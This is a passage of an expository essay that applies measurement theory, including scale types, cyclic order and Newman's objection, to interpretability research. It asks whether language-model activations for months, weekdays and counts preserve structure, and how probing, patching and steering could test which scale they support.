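# Measurement theory as a test of whether neural activations encode a quantity

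## Measurement theory and the types of scale

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent properties of things, and which conclusions those numbers support. Physicists, mathematicians and psychologists developed it between the 1880s and the 1970s. A four-metre rod is twice as long as a two-metre rod. But finishing fourth in a race does not make a runner twice as slow as the one who finished second, and a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, but they differ in how much of it corresponds to relations among the rods, the runners or the days.

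The same problem arises inside neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, and at each layer and each position in the text it computes a list of numbers. This list is called an *activation*, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A *probe* is a simple function that researchers fit to read a value from activations, such as the month that a sentence mentions. A successful probe shows that the value can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it, so researchers also change activations and observe the effect on the output. In *patching*, they replace part of an activation with the corresponding part from a run on a different input. In *steering*, they move the activation in a chosen direction or along a chosen path. Such work has found activations for months arranged in a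 ring and activations for numbers arranged along a helix, which raises the question of which facts about months or numbers these shapes preserve.

### Rods

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, works through the standard example, a set of rigid rods. Two rods laid side by side with their left ends level count as equal if their right ends are also level. If one sticks out, that one is longer. Each rod then gets a number, so that rod x's number is at least as large as rod y's exactly when x is not shorter than y. For a short, a medium and a long rod, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 meet this condition, and so do 1, 5 and 70. The comparisons made so far don't favour one set over the other.

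Rods also combine. Put two of them end to end in a straight line and look for a third rod that matches the pair. Suppose that two copies of the short rod match the middling one, and that the short and the middling rod together match the long one. Write x∘y for x and y laid end to end, and M for the number that a rod gets, and require that

M(x∘y) = M(x) + M(y).

The numbers 1, 5 and 70 are no longer acceptable, because 1 + 1 is not 5. But 1, 2 and 3 are still acceptable, as are 2.54, 5.08 and 7.62, which give the same lengths in centimetres instead of inches. Each further relation that the numbers must preserve narrows the set of acceptable numberings, and the classification of scales follows from this.

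A *relational structure* is a set of things with relations or operations among them, such as "longer than" or "laid end to end". Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, distinguish empirical structures, whose members are things like weights, people or sounds, from numerical ones, whose members are numbers. A *homomorphism* is a mapping from one structure to another that preserves the stated relations and operations. It may give two equally long rods the same number, whereas a homomorphism that gives every rod a different number is an isomorphism. A *representation theorem* is a proof that, if the things satisfy certain conditions, a homomorphism into the chosen numbers exists. A *uniqueness theorem* establishes how any two such homomorphisms can differ.

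With patience, one could check most of the conditions that Luce and Suppes list in *Representational Measurement Theory* by comparing actual rods. Any two rods must be comparable in length, and the comparison must be transitive. The order and grouping in which rods are laid end to end must not affect the result. Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison must not change its result, and two copies of a rod must be longer than one. Two other conditions are harder to check. If a is longer than b, there must be some rod short enough that b extended by it is still shorter than a. And enough copies of any rod, laid end to end, must reach as far as any other rod. Luce and Suppes say that nobody can test this last condition, called the Archimedean condition, directly.

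When the conditions hold, the numbers can be assigned by counting. If rod u is the unit, and ten copies of rod b reach past 27 copies of u but not past 28, then b measures between 2.7 and 2.8 units. A hundred copies of b narrow the range to a hundredth of a unit, and more copies narrow it further. The Archimedean condition guarantees that the counting always ends. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz asked in 1887 what justifies assigning numbers to magnitudes, and in 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder published an improved set of axioms and proofs. Narens and Luce (1986) describe the uniqueness half of the result, which is that any two additive numberings differ only by a positive factor, so choosing a unit fixes all the other numbers.

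Additivity depends on how the rods are combined, not only on the rods themselves. Hand gives an example due to the philosopher Brian Ellis. Instead of laying two rods in a straight line, set them at right angles and let their "sum" be the rod that closes the triangle. Rods of 3 and 4 now combine to a rod of 5, and the numbers that add up are the squares, 9 + 16 = 25. A ruler marked in squared lengths is legitimate for this way of combining rods, so one has to specify which operation the addition of numbers is supposed to represent.

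Suppes and Zinnes point out that for any finite or countable empirical structure, one can always construct a numerical structure with the same pattern, given the freedom to invent the numerical relations. The existence of a structure-preserving mapping is therefore a discovery only when those relations are simple and familiar, like "greater than" and "plus".

### The types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members never agreed. One argued that a law linking sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped develop. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement,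 which differ in how the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

An *admissible transformation* changes the values on a scale but preserves every relation the scale represents. The set of all admissible transformations of a scale defines its type.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | What they leave intact | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | same or different | numbers on runners' shirts |
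| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | finishing places |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | comparisons of differences | temperature in Celsius; the clock time at which a runner finishes |
| Log-interval | x → ax^b, with a, b > 0 | comparisons of ratios | length, if one can only check whether two pairs of rods stand in the same ratio |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | ratios | length; the time a runner takes |
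| Absolute | x → x only | the values themselves | the number of runners |

Stevens defined measurement very loosely, as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Later theorists kept his classification of scales but required the numbers to correspond to relations that hold among the things measured. This approach is now called the representational theory of measurement. Suppes and Zinnes gave an early survey of it, and David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky worked out the axioms for a large family of structures in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* still ranks the representational theory as the most influential mathematical theory in the field.

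The table can be used to test whether statements about measured things are meaningful. A statement is meaningful on a scale if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, applies this test to temperature. If one place is at 20 °C and another at 10 °C, the first number is twice the second. In Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36, so "twice as hot" depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. "The rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice the rise from 20 to 25 °C" remains true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. "Twice as long", said of rods, remains true under every change of unit.

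Finishing places in a race don't support even comparisons of differences. Places 1, 2 and 3 are the same whether the winner was ahead by a second or by ten minutes, so they can't show whether the gap between first and second equals the gap between second and third. Order alone doesn't support comparisons of averages either. Larroulet Philippi compares two groups of minerals on the Mohs scale, which orders minerals by which can scratch which. One group scores 2, 3 and 4 and the other scores 3, 3 and 3, so both average 3. Replacing every score x with 2 to the power x keeps the order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8.

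An interval scale can be built directly from comparisons of differences. In Suppes and Zinnes's example, a listener judges whether the difference in pitch between two sounds is no greater than the difference between two others, so each judgment is about four sounds. Numbers can represent these judgments only if the differences add consistently: if the step from a to b matches the step from a′ to b′, and the step from b to c matches the step from b′ to c′, then the step from a to c must match the step from a′ to c′. The judgments don't determine a zero or a unit, so both can be chosen freely.

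Stevens later added log-interval scales, which are less familiar. Suppose that someone can tell whether two pairs of rods stand in the same ratio but cannot lay rods end to end. Rods of length 1, 2 and 4 count as evenly spaced by ratio, since 2 is to 1 as 4 is to 2. On the ruler marked in squares they measure 1, 4 and 16, which are still evenly spaced by ratio, since 4 is to 1 as 16 is to 4. "Twice as long" has become "four times as long", so only the equality of ratios is meaningful on this scale, not their size. Taking logarithms turns ax^b into b·log x + log a, so a log-interval scale is an interval scale for the logarithm.

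Larroulet Philippi doubts that the list of scale types is complete. A researcher might know that no gap on a scale is three or more times as large as any other gap. This is more than knowing the order of the values but less than knowing that they are equally spaced, and classifying the scale as ordinal discards the extra information. A theorem by Theodore Alper and Louis Narens seems to count against this view. They proved that, on an ordered continuum where some structure-preserving map carries any point to any other, if fixing finitely many values determines the whole scale, then fixing two is always enough (roughly, a zero and a unit). Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, replies that the theorem rules out nothing in practice, because a modeller can drop any of its assumptions, including the continuum. That seems right, so "somewhere between ordinal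 and interval" can be a reasonable conclusion about a set of data.

### Loops

None of the types in the table fits the months. January comes before February, February before March, and so on to December, which comes before January. "Before" is therefore not transitive here, because if it were, January would come before itself.

Items on a cycle, such as the months, can be ordered by comparing three at a time. The notation [a, b, c] means that, going forward from a, one reaches b before c. So [January, April, September] and [April, September, January] both hold, but [September, April, January] fails, because going forward from September one reaches January before April. The American mathematician Edward Huntington published axioms for this relation, called *cyclic order*, in 1916. Under the usual modern axioms, if [a, b, c] holds, then [b, c, a] also holds and [c, b, a] does not. For any three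 different items, either [a, b, c] or [c, b, a] holds. If [a, b, c] and [a, c, d] both hold, then so does [a, b, d].

The circular counterpart of an ordinal scale preserves only cyclic order. Months placed around a circle must come in the right sequence, but the first six can occupy a tenth of the circle and the other six the rest. The admissible transformations are all the one-to-one maps of the circle onto itself that preserve direction around it, however unevenly they stretch or compress its parts.

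We get a stronger scale by adding the relation "the step from a to b is the same as the step from c to d". For example, March to May is the same step as November to January. A placement that preserves both relations must put the twelve months exactly 30 degrees apart, so the only change still allowed is rotating the whole ring. This is a *cyclic interval scale*, in which equal steps are meaningful and the starting point is a convention. It allows fewer changes than an interval scale on a line, where the unit can also be stretched, because twelve steps must lead back to the start. Each step is therefore a twelfth of the loop, whether the full loop is written as 12, 360 or 2π.

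Equal steps alone would not be enough to fix the order of the months around the ring. Suppose we number the months from 0 to 11, multiply each number by five and take the remainder after dividing by 12. January, February, March and April land on 0, 5, 10 and 3. Every one-month step is now a five-place step, so the steps are still equal, but the months are no longer in order around the ring. The circle of fifths rearranges the twelve notes of the octave in much the same way, with seven as the multiplier. Also, if we record only how far apart two months are, and not in which direction, we cannot distinguish the ring from its mirror image.

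As with the rods, what counts as "equal" depends on the chosen relation. The steps here are equal because each is one calendar month. On a ring scaled by days, February would span about 27.6 degrees and January about 30.6.

*Periodic extensive measurement* (Luce, 1971) treats additive measurement for quantities that repeat, a subject with older roots in the mathematics of angles and cyclically ordered groups. The axioms for rods do not carry over unchanged. Two copies of a rod laid end to end are always longer than one, but two turns of 270 degrees in a row leave you at 180 degrees, less than the first turn alone. Combining turns therefore corresponds to adding their sizes and discarding any full circles. Turns still have a true zero, which is no turn at all, and a natural unit, the full circle.

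Turns are amounts, while places on the circle are positions. Stevens noted the same difference for linear time: calendar dates form an interval scale, so no date is twice another, while periods of time form a ratio scale, so one period can be twice another. In the cycle of months, March is a position and "two months" is an amount, a sixth of a full turn. One can add an amount to a position, add two amounts, or find the amount that leads from one position to another. Adding two positions is meaningless because the result depends on how the months are numbered. If January is 1, March plus April is 3 + 4 = 7, which is July. If January is 0, as programmers often count, the sum is 2 + 3 = 5, which is June. If March is 1, as in the early Roman calendar, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is May. March plus two months is May under all three numberings.

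The names September, October, November and December contain the Latin for seven, eight, nine and ten because the Romans once numbered the months from March. They are now months nine to twelve, but the order and spacing of the months did not change when their numbers did. Numbering January as zero or one is therefore arbitrary, and the average of two months depends on where the numbering starts. With January as 1, the mean of December and January is 6.5, in the middle of the year, but with March as 1 it is 10.5, halfway between the two months.

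Measurement theory can use a circle instead of a number line. Luce and Suppes remark that geometries often serve as the representing structure in place of the real numbers.

### Objections to the theory

The psychologist Joel Michell has made the most serious complaint, which is directed less at the theory than at people who assume its conclusions without testing them. Psychologists give a test, obtain scores, and assume that the ability behind the scores is a quantity. According to Michell, they have made no serious attempt to find out whether it is. The claim that an attribute is quantitative, with values that stand in relations of order and addition, is a hypothesis that could be false, since an attribute might only be ordered. Michell does not require a physical operation like laying rods end to end. As Hand explains the view, the additive structure belongs to the attribute and not to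 the objects, so it can exist even when combining objects does not add their values. For example, temperature can be quantitative even though mixing two buckets of water at 20 degrees does not produce water at 40 degrees.

In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced conjoint measurement, a way to test for additive structure without an operation of adding. Take two factors that jointly produce an outcome, as the temperature and pressure of a gas produce its volume, and record only which combinations give more of the outcome. Suppose each level of the first factor has a number t, each level of the second has a number p, and a larger sum t + p means more of the outcome. If t₁ with p₂ gives at least as much as t₂ with p₁, and t₂ with p₃ at least as much as t₃ with p₂, then adding the two inequalities and cancelling shows that t₁ with p₃ must give at least as much as t₃ with p₁. An experimenter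 can check this last comparison, and if it fails, no additive numbering exists.

Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004 that psychologists do run such tests, but indirectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of their argument, psychologists use statistical models that treat the chance of a right answer as a function of the person's ability and the question's difficulty. These models start from the hypothesis that ability is a quantity, and they can fail to fit the data, so a good fit gives the hypothesis some support. This answers the charge that psychologists never put the hypothesis to the test. But a good fit is weaker evidence than a direct check of the ordering, because the models also depend on a particular curve, and an attribute that is merely ordered might have produced data that fit about as well.

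Another objection is that the theory leaves out the process of measuring. It takes comparisons such as "x is not shorter than y" as given, but real comparisons come from instruments that need calibrating and correcting. A metal rod expands when heated, so the same reading can stand for different lengths, depending on the assumed temperature. Matching by eye is also not strictly transitive, even for rods, because two rods can each look the same length as a third yet visibly differ from each other. Any test of the axioms therefore has to allow for noise.

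Luce and Suppes accept the description but deny that it is a fault. They argue that every experiment involves far more than anyone analyses, and that the empirical structure is meant to isolate the part that bears on the hypothesis. Rizza also grants that calibration and error fall outside the mathematics, and treats the theory as a stock of models, more useful in some sciences than in others, rather than as a foundation for all measurement. In 2021 the philosopher Eran Tal had criticised as a myth the idea that one must first extract order and combination from raw, non-numerical observations and only then assign numbers. Rizza agrees that this would be a bad account of laboratory practice but finds nothing in the theorems that requires it. The data in one published model are numbers from the outset, as activations are. Listeners rate sounds numerically, and the theorist then works out how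 the intervals between sounds compare.

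## What it means for activations to preserve the structure of a quantity

Instead of mapping rods to numbers, we now map the values of a variable, such as months, counts or hues, to a network's activations. March is mapped to the activation that the network computes at the word "March" or, since this varies from sentence to sentence, to the average over many sentences. Each relation among the months must then correspond to a relation among the activations. For example, "the step from a to b is the same as the step from c to d" might correspond to "the rotation that takes a's activation to b's also takes c's activation to d's".

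Helmholtz understood numbers and wanted to know whether the magnitudes they represent behave like them. Here we already understand what is being represented, the calendar, and want to know whether the activations behave like it. If a condition fails, we learn something about the network rather than about the months.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that every measurement claim should state the empirical structure, the numerical structure, the mapping between them, and the admissible transformations. The proposal concerns measurements of AI systems themselves, such as a model's leaderboard rank, which is ordinal, or its energy consumption, which is on a ratio scale. The scheme also fits claims about what activations encode, though Perrier does not apply it to them. For months, the empirical structure could be the twelve months with the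 relation "same step", and the numerical structure could be the points of a plane in activation space with the relation "same rotation". The mapping could take each month to its average activation, and the admissible transformations could be all rotations of the whole ring.

The claim that a network "encodes the month" leaves out how the months are arranged in its activations. Suppose a layer has twelve neurons, each active for only one month. A probe can read off the month without error, but any two activations are equally far apart, so January is no nearer to February than to July. Another layer might place the months on a ring in calendar order, and a third might place them along a line, with January and December at opposite ends. A probe could score 100% on all three layers, so each "encodes the month", but only the ring places December next to January. This matters if the network has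 to add two months to November.

### Newman's objection

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman showed why one has to name the relation. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), which argued that we can know the structure of the external world but nothing else about it. Newman defined two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. The relations in the two systems can be different. If A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other two of them know each other, then these four people have a cyclic structure, regardless of where they live.

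Newman pointed out that we learn almost nothing about a set of things from knowing only that *some* relation among them has a certain structure, because any set with the right number of members can be organised to have that structure. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, quote the letter in which Russell conceded the point. Russell wrote that his own statements were "either false or trivial" and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed.

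The same trick works on twelve network activations scattered at random, one for each month. One can list them in pairs, January's with February's, February's with March's, and so on to December's with January's. The relation "appears as a pair on this list" then matches the calendar. But a similar list exists for each of the 39,916,800 ways to arrange twelve months around a loop. So "some relation among the activations mirrors the calendar" means only that the twelve activations are all different. Suppes and Zinnes made much the same point about numerical structures, where a match is too easy to get if one may invent the relations.

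Newman answered the objection that a list of pairs is not a real relation. Take four objects named a, α, β and γ, and suppose we want a relation that links the first to each of the others but links no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and it is not just a list. Russell could still require the relation to be *important*. But on his own theory we know nothing about the relations in the external world except which things they connect, so we have no way to judge their importance. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who ran into the same problem, suggested treating the "natural" relations as a basic notion of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman call it absurd to count that as logic, and they seem right.

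Philosophers still disagree about how far Newman's objection undermines Russell's view. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, denies that Newman has shown structural knowledge to be uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, thinks the answer depends on how the structural claim is read. If we claim only that suitable relations exist, we say only how many things there are, but claiming to know which structure the relations have is much more informative.

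Interpretability researchers are in a better position than Russell was because they can inspect the activations, compute distances and angles, and look up what the next layer does with them. They can therefore name a relation before they check for a match, so the match can fail. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, compared the relations between activations in many small networks. Networks that categorised colours arranged them consistently and in a way that matched human judgements. Networks that recognised faces differed in how they arranged them, and did not always group them by intuitive similarity. A relation invented after the fact would have given a match for the faces as well.

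### Which relations to allow

Researchers usually use only linear maps, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Linear maps are simple, and a neuron in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum, so it could extract whatever a linear probe can extract. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same reasoning among people who decode brain activity.

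Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The researcher maps the activation to a new set of variables, some of which stand for intermediate results of the algorithm. They then replace one of these results with its value from a different input, map back, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the restriction, when the map can be any one-to-one function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every output.

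In practice, a network did not have to solve a task to match an algorithm for it. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on naming the recipient when one of two people gives something to the other. With flexible non-linear maps, they got a perfect match between an algorithm for this task and untrained models with random weights. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, and it improved roughly as the model did. They admit that they can't give a formal reason why this should count in favour of linear maps.

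Requiring linearity can also be too strict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, with a vector's direction giving the symbol and its order of magnitude giving the position in the sequence. The paper's solution is to make the permitted translations part of the claim, so that a network implements an algorithm relative to, say, linear translations, just as a claim that activations preserve structure should name the relation they preserve.

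Requiring a map to be linear is not strict enough for a set as small as the twelve months, because an activation in a language model has thousands of coordinates. If none of the twelve activations is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix sends them to any twelve points we choose, including a perfect ring. For the layer with one neuron per month, the columns of that matrix are the twelve chosen points.

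The same goes for a *step operator*, a single fixed map on activations that turns the state for any value into the state for that value plus a given amount. Some matrix takes each month's activation to the next month's and returns to the start after twelve steps, but another matrix does the same for the months in alphabetical order. So a ring or a step operator fitted to all twelve months may show only that the activations are linearly independent. The fit can show more if the months lie in a plane. With the centre of the ring as zero, the matrix for one step then has only four entries. The steps from January to February and from February to March determine all four, so each of the other ten steps tests the matrix.

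Perhaps, then, we should count only relations that the network's later layers respond to. This rules out patterns that make no difference to the output, but it is easy to test badly. For example, the alphabetical matrix turns the activation for March into exactly the activation for May. If we patch that in, the later layers will respond as they always do to May, whether or not the network uses alphabetical order. Sutter and colleagues' random models also passed a test of this kind. A better test changes the relation itself. If the network relies on even spacing, moving one month a little along the ring should produce errors of a predictable size and direction.

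The remaining safeguard is to test on values that were not used in the fitting. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match broke down, although the map had coped well with new sentences. The result of such a test therefore depends on what is held out. For months, one could leave out all sentences about August and predict where its activation will be. This is easy if the months lie on a flat, evenly spaced ring, but hopeless in the layer with one neuron per month, because August's neuron is silent for all the other months.

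Holding back values is the strongest of these safeguards against Newman's objection, because a list of pairs can't be used to predict anything that is not on the list. It works better for counts, where there are always more numbers to try, than for twelve months or seven weekdays. But it can't show whether the network uses the pattern, because even a perfectly regular ring might have no effect on the network's output. Testing that also requires interventions.

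### Three accounts of encoding

Researchers differ on how much of this structure an activation must preserve to count as encoding a month, and not all of them state their standard.

One standard is structural correspondence. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer described what he called structural representation, in which the relations among the parts of a representation mirror the relations among the things represented. People can then reason about the representation and apply their conclusions to the things themselves, as when someone measures a distance on a map to plan a walk. By this standard, a ring of activations represents the calendar if the named relations among the activations match those among the months. Someone could then read from the ring that May is two steps after March, whether or not the network ever uses that information.

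Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports that philosophers rarely claim a structural correspondence is enough by itself for representation, because correspondences are so common that almost anything would then represent almost anything else. Williams adds that AI researchers sometimes seem to infer representation from correspondence anyway.

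A stricter standard requires the system to use the correspondence. The cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam King define a representation as a *functioning homomorphism*, a structure-preserving mapping from the world to symbols in the brain, where the brain's operations on those symbols guide behaviour successfully because the structure is preserved. An ant that keeps a running sum of its displacements on the outward journey can walk straight home, because adding the internal quantities corresponds to adding the real displacements. The philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and that the matching relation in the world matter to the task.

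Williams's example is the rat's place cells, each of which is active when the rat is in a certain place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of route planning, the brain runs through these links while the rat stands still, and so finds the shortest way to a goal. The corresponding question for a language model is whether it uses the ring of months to work out what comes two months after November. It might instead have memorised all 144 sums of a month and a number from one to twelve, and so answer correctly without using the ring.

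Williams also warns that a network's states may mirror one structure only because that structure resembles another. People often mention neighbouring months together, so the pattern of month names in text may also form a loop. If a model used its ring only to predict which month names appear near each other, it would be using a correspondence, but the ring would represent facts about words rather than the calendar.

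*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists the ability to misrepresent as a criterion for representation, alongside carrying information and being used. Suppose a network has August and September swapped on its ring of months and makes the corresponding mistakes. We would like to say that it misrepresents these two months, but it also perfectly represents a different calendar in which September comes before August. The paper describes the same difficulty for algorithms. If a network almost carries out an algorithm, some more complicated algorithm fits it exactly, mistakes included. Unless we prefer the simpler description, nothing the network does counts as a mistake. For months, we can avoid this problem by specifying the real calendar beforehand.

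The most lenient standard asks only whether one can decode the information. Its great advantage is that it requires no assumptions about format. Pohl and colleagues call this property *sensitivity*. If s is the feature and r the neural response, then

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s),

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing the response reduces it. For twelve equally common months, H(s) is about 3.58 bits. If the activation settles the month, I(s; r) is also 3.58 bits and the sensitivity is 1. But relabelling the activations one to one leaves this number unchanged, so it is the same for a ring, a line and a layer with one neuron per month. In the terms of measurement theory, perfect sensitivity establishes a nominal scale and nothing more.

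Pohl and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from *functionality*, which means that later processes use the information. In their example, someone looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Activity may spill over from the area that registers ripeness into another area that has no role in the decision. One could decode ripeness from the second area, but the activity there would not be functional. They also call a response *specific* to a feature if the feature explains most of the variation in the response, and *invariant* to other features if those features don't affect the response when the first feature's value is held fixed.

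Their survey of research on number in the parietal cortex shows why this is useful. The responses of neurons there are sensitive, because they depend on how many items an animal sees. They are also functional, because silencing these neurons with drugs stopped monkeys from responding to number, and magnetic stimulation of the area impaired the processing of number in humans. Whether the responses are invariant is still disputed, because in one study the number to which an area responded most strongly depended on the size of the items. The area may be responding to a mixture of number and size, in which case a researcher who maps numbers to neural responses has chosen the wrong variable.

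None of the four properties concerns structure. A response could have all of them and still leave open whether the step from two to four corresponds to the step from six to eight. Decoding a quantity from activations does not show what type of scale they support. To determine that, researchers have to check whether the geometry of the activations preserves a specific relation, such as equality of differences, and then intervene to test whether the network uses it.

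### Coordinates and distances

Another difficulty with the geometry is that activation space has arbitrary coordinates. Suppose a layer produces an activation h, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ without changing the product, because WA⁻¹Ah = Wh. The original and modified networks behave identically on every input, but the distances and angles between their activations can be very different.

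For example, suppose the months lie on a circle at intervals of 30 degrees, with January at 0 degrees. Stretching the plane by a factor of two along the axis through January moves a month at angle θ from (cos θ, sin θ) to (2 cos θ, sin θ). January, February, March and April are now at about 0, 16, 41 and 90 degrees, so the equal gaps of 30 degrees between them have become gaps of about 16, 25 and 49 degrees.

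Before the stretch, the step operator was a rotation by 30 degrees. Afterwards it is

(x, y) → (0.866x − y, 0.25x + 0.866y).

Starting from January at (2, 0), the new operator gives (1.73, 0.5) for February, (1, 0.87) for March and (0, 1) for April, and after twelve steps it returns to January. This is because the operator undoes the stretch, rotates by 30 degrees and stretches again. Over twelve steps, each stretch cancels with the undoing that follows it, and the twelve rotations make a full turn. We can recover the 30 degrees from the operator's matrix, because its two diagonal entries add up to 1.73, which is twice the cosine of 30 degrees, and this sum is the same in all coordinates. The months are still evenly spaced in the sense that the same linear map takes each month to the next.

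Points on a straight line are less of a problem because stretching the space changes all the gaps between them by the same factor. Equal gaps remain equal, so one can compare differences without deciding how to measure angles. In general, the changes of coordinates one allows determine which claims remain true, much as a scale's admissible transformations determine its type.

| Changes of coordinates allowed | What survives |
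|---|---|
| none | the value of each neuron |
| rotations and reflections | distances and angles |
| all invertible linear maps | straight lines, equal gaps along a line, linear step operators |
| all continuous one-to-one maps with a continuous inverse | the order of points along an unbroken curve |
| all one-to-one maps | which activations differ, and so how much information they carry |

The fourth row requires an actual curve, because in two or more dimensions a continuous map can move twelve separate points into any order. Sutter and colleagues discuss three common hypotheses about how networks store information: in individual neurons, in linear subspaces, or in arbitrary non-linear subspaces. These correspond to the first, third and last rows.

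To say that two months are 30 degrees apart, one therefore needs a *metric*, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and a reason for choosing it. One possible reason is normalisation. Many language models divide an activation by its overall length before passing it to a layer. Rotating the activations does not affect this step, but stretching them does, so in these models one can't replace h with Ah for an arbitrary matrix A. This is only weak support for using ordinary distances and angles, because normalisation depends on the length of the whole activation, to which the month may contribute little, and the weights that come next can stretch the plane of the months again.

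The network's last layer gives every possible next word a score, so one can also define the distance between two activations by how much these scores differ. This distance does not depend on the coordinates, because the scores do not. For earlier layers, one has to trace how a change in the activation affects the scores through all the layers in between, and the result depends on the prompt. For example, March and April may be far apart when the prompt is about the month but close together when it is about the year.

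Neuroscientists can measure how reliably one can distinguish two nearby values using noisy neural responses, and this measure does not depend on coordinates either. Pohl and colleagues mention a test of this idea with line orientation, in which the smallest difference people could reliably see matched the smallest difference detectable from a model of responses in the primary visual cortex.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch instead base their geometry on meaning. Their *causal inner product* measures angles so that two concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, have perpendicular directions. They estimate it from the vectors that the last layer uses to score words, giving less weight to directions in which these vectors vary widely. The resulting angles are the same in all linear coordinates. But they stipulate that independent concepts should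 be perpendicular, and applying the method to months in a middle layer would need a further argument, since the word vectors belong to the last layer.

A ring can be evenly spaced under one of these metrics and unevenly spaced under another, so anyone who reports that the months are 30 degrees apart should say which metric they used and why. Reporting that a single linear map takes each month to the next does not require choosing a metric.

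## How to test which scale a set of activations supports

Five questions determine which scale a set of activations supports, and each requires more structure than the one before. Each question has one test that only examines the activations and another that changes them.

### Are the values told apart across contexts?

One can test for a nominal scale by fitting a probe to identify the month in some kinds of sentence, such as "The meeting is in March", and then trying it on others, such as "March was wet that year". If the probe still identifies the right month, the activations support at least a nominal scale. In the terms of Pohl and colleagues, they are sensitive to the month and fairly invariant to the rest of the sentence. To check that the probe isn't finding patterns in noise, one can shuffle the month labels, refit the probe, and see whether accuracy drops to one in twelve.

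A probe's accuracy is not evidence of how the activations are spaced. Suppose a network stores the counts 1, 2, 3 and 4 at positions 1, 4, 9 and 16 along a line. A probe flexible enough to take square roots returns 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the even spacing comes from the probe.

The intervention replaces the activation for one value with the activation for another. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told language models that the week now ran in a scrambled order, asked which day follows a given day, and overwrote that day's activation with another day's. In the middle layers of Gemma-31B, one of Google's models, the answer became the successor of the patched-in day for all 42 ordered pairs of days in each of two scrambled orders. A random vector of the same length produced that answer one time in seven, which is chance. So the network reads the day from this activation. But the patch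 replaces the whole activation, so it would work equally well if the activations for the seven days had no particular arrangement.

### Is their order kept?

To test for a loop, one looks for a plane in which the items run around a centre in the right order. Finding the right order is stronger evidence when more orders were possible. Seven weekdays have 360 distinct orders around a loop, because fixing one day leaves 720 orders for the other six, and half of these are the other half reversed. Twelve months have 19,958,400, half of 39,916,800. David and Fomin compared all 5,040 orderings of the seven days and found that the declared order fitted best. Each order around the loop appears 14 times among the 5,040 (seven starting days and two directions), so the declared order fitted better than 359 distinct alternatives.

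A plane that shows the weekdays in calendar order, which has a one in 360 chance of happening at random, is weak evidence unless the researcher chose the plane in advance or tests it on new data. The ten directions in which a layer's activations vary most can be paired into 45 planes, so a network with 60 layers has 2,700. If the days were scattered at random, about seven or eight of those planes would show them in calendar order. For months, the expected number is about 0.0001. Even a ring of months with two neighbours swapped is strong evidence, because only 13 circular orders are that close to the calendar, about one in 1.5 million.

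David and Fomin's patch also provides evidence about order. When the prompt left the week in its usual order, the same patch produced the usual successor instead of the scrambled one. This shows that the answer depends on the order given in the prompt, but not that it depends on the ring, since the network could find the patched-in day in the prompt's list and read off the next line. David and Fomin acknowledge that their patch does not identify the direction in activation space that carries the effect. A more specific test changes only the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the ring. Moving that part forward around the ring from January should make the output pass through February, March and April in turn. Passing this test would still not establish how the months are spaced.

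### Are equal differences kept?

On an evenly spaced ring, the distance between two items depends only on how many steps separate them. Seven items have 21 distances, which should collapse to three values, one each for days one, two and three steps apart. Twelve items have 66 distances, which should collapse to six values. On a circle of radius 1 the six are 0.52, 1.00, 1.41, 1.73, 1.93 and 2.00. The last two differ by less than 4%, so most of the useful evidence comes from months that are close together. (All of this assumes a choice of metric.)

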